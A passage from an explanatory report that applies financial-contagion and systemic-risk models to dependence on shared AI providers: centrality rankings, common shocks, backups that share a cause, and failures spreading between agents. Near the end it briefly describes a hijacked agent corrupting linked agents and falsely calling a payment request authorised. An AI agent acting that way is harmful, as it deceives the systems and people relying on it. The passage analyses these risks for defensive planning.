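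The case for dense links is weaker than these examples suggest, for two reasons. First, modellers usually hold each bank's total lending fixed as they add links, so every new link makes the others smaller. If new links bring new lending, much of this dilution is lost. Gai and Kapadia acknowledge that if lending grew faster than the number of links, more links would always mean more contagion, though they think such growth unlikely. Second, banks may take bigger risks once they feel protected. Glasserman and Young report that Brusco and Castiglionesi added this behaviour to a version of Allen and Gale's model and found that the dense network became less stable than the ring.

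Real banking systems don't look much like either arrangement. One study of 1,802 German banks found a core of 45 large banks closely linked to each other, with the rest attached around the edge. *Solvency distress contagion risk* (Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson, 2021), a Bank of England staff paper, found that sparse, uneven networks like this are particularly prone to contagion. The paper deals with distress, in which a bank's troubles reduce the value of its debts before it defaults.

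### Forced sales: contagion without lending

Banks can also harm each other through market prices. When a failing bank sells its investments in a hurry, their price drops, and every other owner of the same investments becomes poorer. Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2012), in *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, built a model in which this is the only way for trouble to spread. Their network links banks to assets, with no loans between banks at all. A bank fails when the fall in the value of its portfolio exceeds its equity. It then sells everything, and the price of each asset j changes by the rule

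new price = old price × fⱼ(xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the fraction of the asset that failed banks have sold and fⱼ falls as xⱼ rises. The modeller recalculates all the portfolios at the new prices, checks for new failures and repeats.

Leverage, the ratio of a bank's risky assets to its equity, determines how much of a price fall it can survive. Gai and Kapadia add forced sales to their model with a rule under which the price drops by 10% when banks have sold a tenth of the asset. Suppose a failed bank sells 5% of all the bonds of a certain kind, which by that rule lowers their price by about 5%. A second bank, which has never dealt with the first, has put all its money into the same bonds. It loses half its equity if its leverage is 10, but if its leverage is 30, a level that Caccioli and colleagues describe as not uncommon among banks, it loses more than its equity and fails. If it also owned 5%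 of the bonds, its sale takes the total price fall to 10%. That threatens banks with leverage above 10, whereas the first sale threatened only those above about 20.

Caccioli and colleagues test whether such a spiral can run through the whole system by sorting banks into types and estimating how many banks of each type fail, on average, because one bank of another type fails. These averages form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue serves as the branching ratio, so cascades die out if it is below one. The method considers one failed bank at a time, so it misses any bank that could survive either of two failures but not both. This makes the true system somewhat less stable than the estimate, though simulations still roughly agreed with it.

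In the model, the system was always stable below a critical level of leverage. Above that level, the effect of spreading investments over more assets depended on how many assets each bank held. When banks held very few, they had too little in common for trouble to spread. Banks that held a great many could survive a fall in any few of them. Between these extremes, banks shared enough assets for trouble to spread and were still vulnerable to a fall in a few of them. In part of this range, cascades were rare but brought down the whole system. Networks of shared investments can therefore be "robust yet fragile", as lending networks can.

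The model deliberately has banks do nothing until they fail, on the assumption that a crisis leaves them no time to adjust. In reality, many banks sell assets earlier to raise cash or reduce their leverage, so prices can start falling before any bank has failed. Real banks are also exposed to contagion through lending and through common holdings at the same time. Caccioli's review reports that the two together can cause more damage than the sum of what each causes alone. For example, loan losses may leave a bank with a buffer too thin to survive a price drop that it would otherwise have withstood.

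### How large is contagion through lending?

When researchers put real balance sheets into models of direct lending, they usually find little contagion. Gai and Kapadia report mixed results from national studies, with Furfine and Wells finding limited scope for contagion in the United States and the United Kingdom, and others finding somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. Christian Upper compared such simulations in 2011 and concluded that contagious defaults were unlikely but could not be ruled out. Analysts often lacked data on who had lent to whom, and common methods for estimating the missing loans spread them too evenly, which can understate the danger.

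Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, avoided that problem by looking for an upper limit that can be calculated without a map of the links. The reasoning starts from a simple case in their survey. A mortgage company has assets of 100 and equity of 5, and owes 95 to an investment bank that also has equity of 5. A loss of 5 wipes out the mortgage company's equity, but the loss must reach 10 to wipe out the investment bank's as well. Under the loss distributions they consider, if the mortgage company has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that its losses also bring down the investment bank is less than one in 10,000. Large losses do happen, but when banks fail together, it is usually because each has made its own bad loans.

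For a whole system of similar banks, the links between them raise the expected loss by at most

δ / (1 − β)

where δ is the probability that a bank fails because of its own losses, and β is the largest share of any bank's debts that it owes to other financial firms. The rest of a bank's debts are to households and companies, so losses leak out of the banking system as they travel. In data on 90 large European banks, Glasserman and Young estimated a maximum β of 0.43 and a median of only 0.119. If δ is 1%, the links add no more than 0.01/0.57, or about 1.8%, to the expected loss.

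This is a strong result, because it holds for any pattern of lending and even if the banks' outside losses are correlated. But it concerns the average loss, and a system that is robust yet fragile can have a low average and a terrible worst case. It also excludes some distributions in which enormous losses are fairly common. And it assumes once more that bankruptcy is free. If every 1 by which a failed bank falls short of its debts destroys a further γ, the limit becomes

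δ / (1 − (1 + γ)β)

With β at 0.43, a γ of 0.5 raises the limit from 1.8% to about 2.8%. A γ of 1.2 raises it to over 18%, and at a γ of about 1.33 the formula no longer gives a limit. In the abstract of the published version, Young and Glasserman (2014) stress that bankruptcy costs and loss of confidence can magnify a shock well beyond simple spillover.

Regulation also keeps direct contagion small. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, limits a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25% of its core capital, or 15% between the largest global banks. At the 25% limit, at least four borrowers would have to default and repay nothing before those losses alone could wipe out the bank's core capital.

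### How the models fared in 2008

The crisis of 2007–2009 was a major test of these ideas, and models of direct lending captured only a small part of it. The closest thing to a cascade of defaults was the near-collapse of the insurer AIG, which had sold banks guarantees against losses on mortgages and other assets. As the mortgages deteriorated, the banks demanded more collateral, and AIG ran out of money before many of the losses it had insured against had occurred. The US government paid AIG's debts to the banks, so nobody knows how far the failures would have spread.

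The crisis that followed Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy looked more like a run than a chain of defaults. The main direct casualty was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund (a place where companies and households park cash) that held Lehman's debt. Frightened investors then withdrew from similar funds that held none, and lenders hoarded cash. Glasserman and Young show that clearing models can describe a simple run if the direction of payments is reversed, so that banks withdraw money from each other instead of failing to repay it. Hoarding is harder to model. In one of their illustrations, a bank that loses 50 of funding could cover the loss with 10 of cash and 40 recalled from other banks, but a frightened bank might instead recall the whole 200 it has lent.

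Common holdings probably caused more of the damage. Caccioli and colleagues report that these holdings are widely believed to have been the main channel of contagion. An earlier warning came in August 2007, when several hedge funds with similar computerised strategies suffered heavy losses within days. One fund's sales pushed down the prices of shares that the others held, and their algorithms began selling too. Caccioli's review also describes a common-holdings model by Huang and colleagues, which was tested after the crisis using balance sheets from 2007. It identified a significant portion of the US banks that failed between 2008 and 2011. That is encouraging, though explaining a crisis afterwards is much easier than predicting one.

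Central bankers had little of this available at the time. Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, said in November 2010 that "in the face of the crisis, we felt abandoned by conventional tools". He was criticizing the standard models of the economy, and his criticism helped draw attention to network models.

### What central banks do with them now

Central banks have since built models in the Eisenberg–Noe tradition into their stress tests, according to *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks* (2025). A stress test estimates which banks would run short of capital in a hypothetical recession or market crash. Adding a network model lets the tester trace how losses would spread from those banks to others.

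The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a yearly estimate of the danger from forced sales. Liberty Street Economics' *Banking System Vulnerability* (2025) explains the method, in which economists assume that all assets lose value by the same proportion and that banks sell some of them to bring their leverage back down. They then estimate how far the sales would depress prices and divide the resulting losses by the banks' capital. This Fire-Sale Vulnerability Index jumped in 2022, when rising interest rates reduced the value of banks' bonds, and reached a level last seen in 2009. By mid-2025 it had reversed more than half of that increase but was still above the low levels of 2015 to 2022. Changes in leverage explained most of the rise and the fall.

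Economists can use the index to compare years and to see whether the danger comes from the banks' size, their leverage or the similarity of their holdings. The index does not estimate the probability of a forced sale, because economists choose the initial shock.

### What each model needs

All three families need the same four ingredients, though they fill them in differently.

| | Clearing | Threshold cascade | Forced sales |
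|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Who owes how much to whom | Who has lent how much to whom | Who owns how much of which asset |
| Sizes | Each bank's outside assets and total debts | Each bank's total lending to other banks | Each bank's portfolio and the size of each market |
| Buffers | Equity | Equity | Equity, usually expressed through leverage |
| Rule of failure | The bank has less than it owes, and its lenders share what it has | Losses on failed borrowers exceed equity, at an assumed loss rate | The fall in the portfolio's value exceeds equity, and the bank sells everything |

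Analysts can get banks' sizes and buffers from published accounts. Links between banks are mostly confidential, and even regulators rarely see all of them. A forced-sale model also needs an estimate of how far prices drop when banks sell, which is least certain in a panic, when it matters most. With all four inputs, an analyst can simulate each bank's failure in turn and compare the damage. DebtRank ranks banks by this damage, including the harm from banks that are in distress but have not failed.

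## Which measure of centrality would find the provider that matters most?

Centrality measures how important a node is to a network, under a stated definition of importance. Different definitions often produce different rankings, so a regulator has to choose one before deciding which AI provider to watch. A network small enough to check by hand shows where the rankings differ.

### A small network of providers and users

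The network has two layers, with providers in the upper layer and user organisations in the lower one. Each link from a provider to a user organisation has a dependence, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of the organisation's work that stops if the provider fails. User organisations can also depend on each other, so some links stay within the lower layer. Each user organisation has a value, which is its share of the network's total worth.

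Provider P1 serves two hospitals, worth 0.15 each, and two banks, worth 0.20 each. All four depend on it by 0.2. Provider P2 serves only a clearing house, which settles trades between banks. The clearing house is worth 0.30 and depends on P2 by 0.8, and each bank depends on the clearing house by 0.5. The values add up to 1. The providers have no value here because the aim is to measure the harm to everybody else.

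### Counting links

The simplest measure is degree, the number of users a provider has. P1 has four and P2 has one. Degree is easy to collect and is roughly what people mean when they call a provider dominant, but it counts a hospital that an outage would barely affect the same as a clearing house that would nearly stop. Adding up the dependences instead of the users gives 0.8 for both providers. Neither measure includes the banks' reliance on the clearing house.

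Eigenvector centrality is meant to include such indirect effects by making a node's score proportional to the total score of the nodes that depend on it, but on this network every node scores zero. No node depends on the hospitals or the banks, so they score zero. Only the banks depend on the clearing house, so it scores zero too, and then so do both providers. The same happens in any network where dependence never loops back. Ignoring the direction of the links gives nonzero scores, but P1 then scores about three times as high as P2, mostly because it has more neighbours.

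Katz centrality avoids the zeros by giving every node a point of its own. The score of node i is

Kᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (1 + β Kⱼ)

where Wᵢⱼ is how much j depends on i, and β is a damping factor that makes distant effects count for less. With β at 0.5, the clearing house scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so P2 scores 0.8 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.2, against 0.8 for P1. If the analyst knows only who is linked to whom and sets every dependence to 1, P1 wins again, by 4 to 2. Katz centrality also gives each organisation the same single point, whatever its value.

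### DebtRank

*DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) starts from a version of the Katz formula that uses economic values in place of points. This version overcounts distress when the network contains loops. If two banks have lent to each other, distress at the first weakens the second, which weakens the first again, and the formula keeps adding these repeated effects forever. Damping shrinks them, but the total can still exceed the value of the whole network. Deleting the loops would be no better, because it would also remove many real links.

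Their solution was to let each node pass on its distress only once. Every node has a level of distress h, from 0 (healthy) to 1 (failed), and is in one of three states: undistressed, distressed or inactive. In each round the distress of node i becomes

hᵢ(t) = min( 1, hᵢ(t−1) + Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ hⱼ(t−1) )

where the sum covers only the nodes that were in the distressed state in the previous round. An undistressed node that receives any distress enters the distressed state, passes on its share in the next round and then becomes inactive. For banks, Wⱼᵢ is the amount that i has lent to j divided by i's capital, with a maximum of 1. When nothing more is moving, DebtRank is the sum of each node's distress times its value, minus the distress that the analyst put in at the start.

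In the example, the dependences take the place of the lending ratios.

| Round | P1 fails | P2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 = 1 | P2 = 1 |
| 2 | Each hospital and bank: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | Clearing house: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| 3 | No further effect | Each bank: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Impact | 0.2 × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.20) = **0.14** | 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.4 × (0.20 + 0.20) = **0.40** |

P2 has only one user, but its failure does nearly three times as much damage as the failure of P1, which has four. The clearing house alone accounts for 0.24, more than P1's total. The knock-on effect on the banks adds 0.16, although they have no contract with P2 and may never have heard of it.

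Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to the 22 institutions that borrowed most from the US Federal Reserve's emergency programmes in the financial crisis. The default of one of them would have affected 8% of the network's value on average early in the crisis and 52% at its peak. At the peak, many could affect more than 70% although each held less than 10% of the assets. The correlation between DebtRank and size was always below 0.4, which is the best evidence that the measure adds something to a list of the biggest banks. The rise over time is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had no data on loans between the institutions. They used shareholdings from the end of 2007 as a stand-in and strengthened the links as share prices fell, without changing which institutions were linked.

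The rule that each node passes on distress only once can understate distress when a small effect reaches a node before a larger one. Suppose that the banks also use P2 directly, with a dependence of 0.1, and that a shop has a dependence of 0.5 on one of them. That bank reaches a distress of 0.1 in round 2 and passes 0.05 on to the shop. In round 3 the clearing house's distress raises the bank's to 0.5, but the bank has already passed on distress once, so the shop stays at 0.05 when it should be at 0.25.

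Caccioli's review, *Understanding Financial Contagion*, describes a later version of DebtRank that drops the rule and lets losses circulate until they settle. If the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of lending ratios is above one, even a tiny shock grows until some bank defaults. When Bardoscia and colleagues used this version and added links at random, holding each bank's total lending fixed, the system tended to become less stable because the new links created loops. In Gai and Kapadia's model, by contrast, dense links protect banks by diluting losses. The results differ partly because DebtRank has no threshold. A bank that loses a tenth of its equity passes on a tenth, whereas in a threshold model it would pass on nothing. Many AI failures probably have thresholds. A hospital may manage for an hour without its triage tool and harm no one else, but a linear rule would still pass a little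 harm along every link.

### Suppliers, fine-tunes and fallbacks

A map of contracts would miss much of the dependence on AI models. Suppose both hospitals buy a triage tool from a software supplier. They depend on the tool by 0.5, and the tool depends on P2 by 0.8. If P2 fails, each hospital now reaches a distress of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which adds 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 and takes P2's impact to 0.52. DebtRank handles this without any change to the formula, as long as the map includes the supplier. The hospitals can't be relied on to add it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that individual firms cannot see that a whole sector has built on the same few models.

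Fine-tunes need a different correction. In the original example, a medical software company might sell the two hospitals a fine-tune of P2's model, which they run on their own machines and depend on by 0.5. On a list of vendors, the company would appear as a third provider with an impact of 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. If P2's servers go down, the fine-tune keeps working and P2's impact is still 0.40. But if the base model has a flaw that the fine-tune inherits in full, P2's impact includes the hospitals and rises to 0.55. A provider therefore needs at least two centrality scores, one for availability failures and one for silent failures, and the rankings could differ. Banks have had a similar problem with their own pricing models, and the trade publication Risk.net reports in *This tangled web* that network studies are helping them find where those models depend on each other.

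The remaining correction is for substitutability. Suppose that the clearing house keeps an older system ready, which halves its dependence on P2 from 0.8 to 0.4. P2's failure then causes a distress of 0.4 at the clearing house and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 at each bank, so its impact is

0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20

The impact has halved too, because every later step is a multiple of that first link. P2 still ranks above P1, and the order would change only if the fallback cut the dependence below 0.28. A regulator who wasn't sure whether the true figure was 0.4 or 0.8 could therefore still say which provider mattered more. The dependence also varies with time. It may be 0.8 in the first minutes of an outage, before anybody has started the old system, and 0.8 again after a week if the old system can't carry a full load.

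A fallback also has to be independent of what it replaces. Suppose the clearing house's fallback is P1's model instead of an older system. With one provider down at a time, the impacts are still 0.14 and 0.20. With both down, the clearing house's distress returns to 0.8, each bank's reaches 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the total is 0.54, the same as with no fallback. No ranking of single providers can show this. Battiston and colleagues also calculate DebtRank for groups of nodes, and the overlapping outages of September 2026 are a good reason to do the same for pairs of providers.

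Jackson and Pernoud (2025) generalize this point in *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks*. They define a bank's centrality as what its default adds to the total cost of bankruptcies. That amount depends on the condition of the other banks, and it is small if they can absorb the default or are already failing. Jackson and Pernoud also find that the best policy can be to restrict one core bank and leave an identical one unrestricted, so even a perfect ranking wouldn't settle which banks to regulate.

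### Measures from share prices

Other economists look at how share prices move together instead of mapping links. *Systemic Risk Measures* (Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret, 2024) sets out the two best-known measures. CoVaR builds on value at risk, the loss that a firm or a market exceeds only 5% of the time. The usual form, ΔCoVaR, is the difference between the whole financial sector's value at risk when one firm is having a very bad week and when that firm is having an ordinary one. A large difference suggests that the firm and the sector get into trouble together, but it doesn't show that one causes the other, since a rise in interest rates could hit both.

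SRISK estimates how much capital a firm would lack in a market crash:

SRISK = k × (E(1 − L) + D) − E(1 − L)

E is the market value of the firm's shares, D is its debts, L is the fraction of their value the shares would lose if the market fell 40% over six months, and k is the fraction of its assets the firm should hold as capital, usually 8%. A bank with shares worth 10, debts of 90 and an L of 50% would have 5 of capital left after such a fall and need 0.08 × 95 = 7.6, so its SRISK is the shortfall of 2.6.

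Acharya and colleagues require at least three years of share returns for each firm, and most of the leading AI companies have been private. SpaceX, which owns Grok, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that OpenAI might wait until 2027. Under the three-year rule, the first estimate for Anthropic would be possible in late 2029.

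The main problem with these measures is that they are about money, and more data won't fix that. Take an AI company with shares worth 100 and debts of 5, whose shares would lose 60% in a crash. Its SRISK is 0.08 × 45 − 40 = −36.4, a comfortable capital surplus, and it would be the same if every hospital in the country depended on the company's model. CoVaR might do slightly better if investors sold bank shares whenever a provider's shares fell sharply. But they could be selling because they had lost confidence in AI profits, while every model was still running normally.

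### The score for globally important banks

Bank regulators use a much simpler measure than any of these. The Basel Committee scores each large bank in five equally weighted categories: size, interconnection, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. The categories contain twelve indicators, such as payments made and assets held for customers. A bank's score is the weighted average of its share of the sample total for each indicator, in hundredths of a per cent, so a bank with 5% of every total scores 500. *Basel III capital surcharges for G-SIBs fail to control systemic risk* (Poledna, Bochmann and Thurner, 2016) describes a version in which a score of 130 put a bank in the lowest of five buckets, where it had to hold extra capital of 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rose to 3.5% in the highest bucket. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains that regulators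 keep the top bucket empty to deter further growth, and proposes that AI companies' obligations should also grow with their systemic importance.

A score like this is attractive for AI because it needs a form from each provider and no map of links. Its weakness is that it adds factors where DebtRank multiplies them. In the original example, P1 has 70% of the value served and 80% of the provider links, while P2 has 30% and 20%. If the dependences of 0.2 and 0.8 stand for difficulty of replacement, P1 has 20% of that and P2 has 80%. With equal weights, P1 scores 57% and P2 43%, so the score picks the wrong provider. It would pick P2 only if substitutability had more than about 45% of the weight. "Systemicness", a measure by Greenwood that *Systemic Risk* (2019) lists among the alternatives, multiplies a bank's size, leverage and connectedness, so a large size can't make up for a tiny value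 on another factor.

Poledna and colleagues tested the Basel score in a simulated economy of households, firms and banks. Capital surcharges at the official levels barely reduced the largest losses. The researchers then raised the surcharges and changed the score's weights. When the score counted only what banks owed to other banks, the surcharges did reduce the largest losses. When it counted only what banks had lent to each other, medium-sized losses became more likely and the large ones remained. They argue that lending makes a bank vulnerable to other banks' failures, while borrowing makes it a danger to its lenders, and that the official indicators give more weight to lending. The result is suggestive at best, because the simulation left out complexity and cross-border activity, and two of the three researchers had already proposed a tax that the study tested as a rival policy. The distinction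 still applies to AI. Relying on one cloud company makes a provider more likely to fail, but the damage from its failure depends on the organisations that rely on it.

### Do the rankings predict real losses?

For banks, there is good evidence on a slightly different question, which is how well the share-price measures identify banks that are about to fail. Acharya and colleagues tested them against 51 failures among 1,131 listed US banking groups between 1959 and 2023. They report the area under the curve, which is the chance that a bank about to fail scores worse than one that isn't; a coin toss would get 0.5. For failures within a year, SRISK divided by the value of the bank's shares reached 0.911. Leverage at market prices, which ignores the rest of the system, reached 0.887. CoVaR and the other measures based only on shares moving together did worse than those that include leverage.

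These figures show which banks were likely to fail, whereas centrality is supposed to show whose failure would hurt others most. A village bank with no capital left would be very likely to fail, but its failure would do little harm to other banks. In slides on the study, Acharya and colleagues say their goal is to rank how vulnerable banks are during a period of stress. Their results on lending come closer to measuring wider harm. Each extra percentage point of ΔCoVaR before a period of stress was associated with quarterly loan growth about 1.4 points lower during it. This result covers only the bank's own lending, though slower loan growth also affects borrowers.

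DebtRank has had no comparable test. Battiston and colleagues found that it rose well before the peak of the crisis, while the measures they compared it with did not, but that tests only timing, and in a single crisis. A direct test of impact would need many large banks to fail without a rescue, and governments usually rescue the banks that rank highest.

Nobody seems to have tested centrality rankings of technology suppliers against real losses. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) studies concentration among AI vendors, but in a synthetic banking system, so it can't show whether a ranking would match real losses. Testing should be easier for AI providers than for large banks, because AI providers fail more often and nobody bails them out of an outage. Researchers could publish a ranking, wait for the next few outages and compare the predicted damage with what user organisations lost. They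 would need to know which organisations were using which model during each outage, and they would learn little about silent failures.

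## Is a shared model a source of contagion or a common shock?

DebtRank follows harm along links, one step at a time, but when a shared model fails, much of the harm comes in the first step, as a common shock. The risk from a common shock depends on how likely the model is to fail and how many organisations use it, while the risk from contagion depends on how many further failures each failure causes. The two risks also need different safeguards. Disconnecting two hospitals' networks stops a computer worm from crossing between them, but it doesn't protect them from a flaw in a model that both use.

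A shared model mainly creates common shocks. It can also lead to contagion if AI agents pass failures to each other or if users who leave a failed provider overload the next one.

### Independent losses average out

The standard mathematics of common shocks comes from bank lending. *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991) considers a portfolio of equal loans to companies whose values tend to rise and fall together. In the one-factor model that grew out of this work, a single factor, such as the state of the economy, affects every borrower, and all other influences are independent from one borrower to the next.

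*A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (Gordy, 2002) gives a simple example. The economy is in recession with probability 1/4, in ordinary times with probability 1/2 and in expansion with probability 1/4. A borrower's probability of default is 2% in a recession, 1% in ordinary times and 0.4% in an expansion, which averages 1.1%. If defaults were independent, a bank with 10,000 such loans would nearly always have between 80 and 140 defaults. Because the borrowers share an economy, it has about 200 in a recession and 40 in an expansion. Lending to ten times as many borrowers would make the recession default rate vary less around 2%, but wouldn't lower its average.

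Vasicek (2002), in *Loan portfolio value*, derives the pattern of losses that a very large portfolio approaches. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes how bank regulators turned it into a capital rule. The central part of the rule is the share of loans that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse:

N[ (G(d) + √ρ × G(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ) ]

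Here d is the average probability of default, ρ is the correlation between the borrowers' asset values, N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. If d is 1% and ρ is zero, 1% of the loans default even in the terrible year. A ρ of 0.05 raises this to 4.7%, and a ρ of 0.2 to nearly 15%, although the average over all years is still 1%.

A shared AI model affects its users much as the economy affects a bank's borrowers, but the analogy is imperfect. Gordy shows that a bank can calculate the capital for each loan separately only if every loan is a tiny part of the portfolio and a single factor drives all the correlation. Gordy calls the single-factor assumption "empirically untenable" even for banks. Both conditions look less plausible for AI, because one clearing house matters more than thousands of small clinics, and user organisations share cloud providers as well as several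 different models. A regulator therefore can't assess each organisation's use of AI separately and add up the results.

### The floor under a shared model

Nagaraj and Lee apply this reasoning to AI agents, and it works equally well for user organisations. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The tail level t sets that percentage, so t = 0.95 means the worst 5%.

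Suppose that each user's loss has two parts. One is its own, independent of everybody else's, with an average of m. The other is a common shock: with probability p the shared model fails, and users lose M each on average. Now take the average loss over all users. As their number grows, their own losses average out to m. The shock doesn't average out, because everybody has it at the same time. The average loss is therefore M + m with probability p, and m otherwise. If p is no larger than 1 − t, every case with a shock falls within the worst 1 − t of cases and makes up a fraction p/(1 − t) of them. The expected shortfall therefore tends to

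Mp/(1 − t) + m

however many users there are. With M = 100, p = 0.01, t = 0.95 and m = 1, the shock appears in a fifth of the worst cases, and the floor is 100 × 0.2 + 1 = 21. The expected loss is only 100 × 0.01 + 1 = 2.

The table compares this with a world where each user runs its own model and has the same 1% chance of losing 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, every user's other losses are exactly 1.

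| Number of users | Expected shortfall, separate models | Expected shortfall, one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 21 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 21 |

The expected loss is 2 in every cell. An insurer with 10,000 customers could cover them with a small reserve if they used separate models, but would gain nothing from the extra customers if they all shared one.

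The theorem assumes that the shock either happens or doesn't, and that users' own losses are independent, with the same distribution and a finite variance. Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula by simulating up to 2,048 agents, which tests the algebra but not whether the model matches real systems. They warn that their numbers are illustrative, and that the probability of a shock, p, is among the hardest to estimate because the whole record may contain one such event or none. The theorem therefore proves that a floor exists, but not that it is high enough to worry about. In the example, the floor would be 3 if p were 0.001 and 41 if it were 0.02.

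The choice of t also matters, because it can hide the benefit of using more than one model. Suppose half the users move to a second model, which fails independently with the same probability of 0.01. The average user now loses 50 instead of 100 in a single failure, but failures happen nearly twice as often. All the failures still fall within the worst 5% of cases, so the expected shortfall at t = 0.95 stays at 21. At t = 0.99 it drops from 101 to 51.5. A regulator who used only the 95% figure would wrongly conclude that adding the second model had no benefit.

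### Harm that nobody can undo

Some harm is irreversible, such as a payment that nobody can recall or a wrong treatment that a patient has already received. Nagaraj and Lee give this a separate theorem. In their example, an agent causes irreversible harm of size 1 in 1% of cases normally and in 50% during a common shock, which has a probability of 3%. At t = 0.95 the floor for a large fleet is

0.01 + 0.49 × 0.03/0.05 = 0.304

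Halving the exposed share of the fleet lowers the floor to 0.157, and so does a safeguard that prevents half of the extra harm. Doing both lowers it to about 0.084. Checking the agents' work afterwards, however thoroughly, has no effect on the floor. For hospitals, the paper concludes that faster audits cannot replace requiring a person to approve the most urgent decisions before anyone acts on them.

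The conclusion about audits follows from the assumption that checks come only after the harm. That is reasonable for a single decision but less so for a fault that lasts a week. If an audit catches the first ten bad recommendations, the hospital can switch the tool off before the thousandth. The theorem doesn't include time, so it leaves out this benefit. In the later continuous-time version, detection reduces how often harmful events occur but doesn't limit how bad each one can be.

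### Backups that share a cause

Nuclear engineers deal with common shocks on a smaller scale. A power plant may have two emergency pumps in case one fails, but the two may share a design fault, an installer, a maintenance team or an overheated room. The simplest common-cause model divides a component's failures into independent ones and shared ones. If f is the probability that a component fails and b is the fraction of its failures that are shared, both components fail with probability

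bf + ((1 − b)f)²

With f = 0.001 and b = 0.1, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.0001 + 0.00000081. If the pumps failed independently, it would be f², or 0.000001, which is about 100 times smaller. A third identical pump would hardly help, because in this model a shared failure stops every pump in the group. More detailed versions, which US plants have used for decades, separately estimate how often two, three or more components fail together.

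The same formula applies to a hospital with a backup AI model. Suppose the main model and the backup are each down 0.5% of the time, which is realistic for some of the services that failed in September 2026. Without a backup, the hospital would lose its AI for about 44 hours a year.

| Shared fraction of failures, b | Time per year with both models down |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes |
| 0.01 | 39 minutes |
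| 0.1 | 4.6 hours |
| 1 | 44 hours |

At b = 0.1, a backup still removes about nine-tenths of the downtime, so it is worth having. But a hospital that planned for 13 minutes of downtime would be badly unprepared.

Nobody appears to have estimated b for AI providers. Nuclear engineers look for shared hardware, design and maintenance, and an analyst could at least look for the AI equivalents, such as a common cloud region, a common base model and updates on the same day. The value of b also depends on the kind of failure. Two unrelated models in one data centre may have a high b for outages and a low one for silent failures. The reverse is true for a model and its fine-tune on the hospital's own computers. Even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes, so b for silent failures is unlikely to be zero.

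### Agents that pass failures to each other

Contagion needs a link that can carry a failure from one user to another. AI agents create such links when they share login credentials, use each other as tools or act on what another agent has written. If an attacker takes over one agent, that agent may corrupt those linked to it, which may then corrupt others.

If each agent has links to ten others and a failure crosses a link 15% of the time, each failure directly causes 1.5 more on average, so the branching ratio R is 1.5. Nagaraj and Lee use a standard result for large random networks to find S, the share of the fleet that fails in a large outbreak. An agent escapes only if no failure reaches it over any of its links. When a share S of the fleet has failed, an average of RS failures would have reached each agent, and the probability that none reached a particular agent is exp(−RS). Since 1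 − S is the share that escapes,

S = 1 − exp(−RS)

When R is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0, so large outbreaks don't happen. A large outbreak reaches 18% of the fleet at R = 1.1, about 58% at R = 1.5, and about 80% at R = 2. S, the fraction of the fleet reached, is also the probability that a randomly chosen first failure starts a large outbreak, so at R = 1.5 about 42% of first failures don't start one.

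Segmentation divides the fleet into groups that cannot pass failures to each other. With four equal groups and R = 1.5, a failure that starts in one group can reach at most about 15% of the fleet instead of 58%, though it spreads just as widely within that group. This protection depends on the failure starting in only one group, and Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker who gets into every group can still reach the full 58%. A common shock can do the same without an attacker, because a flaw in the base model is already present in every group. Running different models in different parts of the fleet helps against both problems, since an attack on one model may not work on another.

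Agents can also mislead each other without any technical flaw. For example, a compromised agent may ask another to make a payment and falsely describe the request as authorised. Suppose each compromised agent passes on an average of 0.8 failures through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion. Neither route could sustain a large outbreak alone, but together they give R = 1.2, and an outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. An operator who had separated the agents' networks but not their messages would miss the persuasion route. Adding the two averages is correct only if a persuaded agent can spread failures by both routes. If it can pass on only the false request, R stays below 1 and there is no large outbreak.

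How much contagion matters depends on what the agents do. Nagaraj and Lee expect contagion between clinical triage tools to be mild, because the tools don't directly compromise one another. Coding agents that share repositories and credentials are more exposed, as are financial agents that share payment systems.

### Agents that copy each other

Agents can amplify a shock by reacting to each other. Trading agents, for example, might each sell because the others are selling. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, each agent adds a fraction λ of the others' average loss to its own. This divides the fleet's average loss by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, the floor in the earlier example rises from 21 to 42 and the expected loss from 2 to 4.

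If the strength of copying, λ, is constant and there is no common shock, copying raises the average loss of a large fleet but adds no tail risk. But if agents copy each other more under stress, their losses rise together in bad times even when every agent runs on a different model, so buying from more providers doesn't help.

The evidence for such copying is mixed. Nagaraj and Lee describe a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a herding test first run on financial professionals. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But when instructed to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in some of the cases where doing so was profitable. The tendency to copy therefore depends partly on the operator's instructions. No experiment has yet tested whether it increases under stress.

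### Users who overload the next provider

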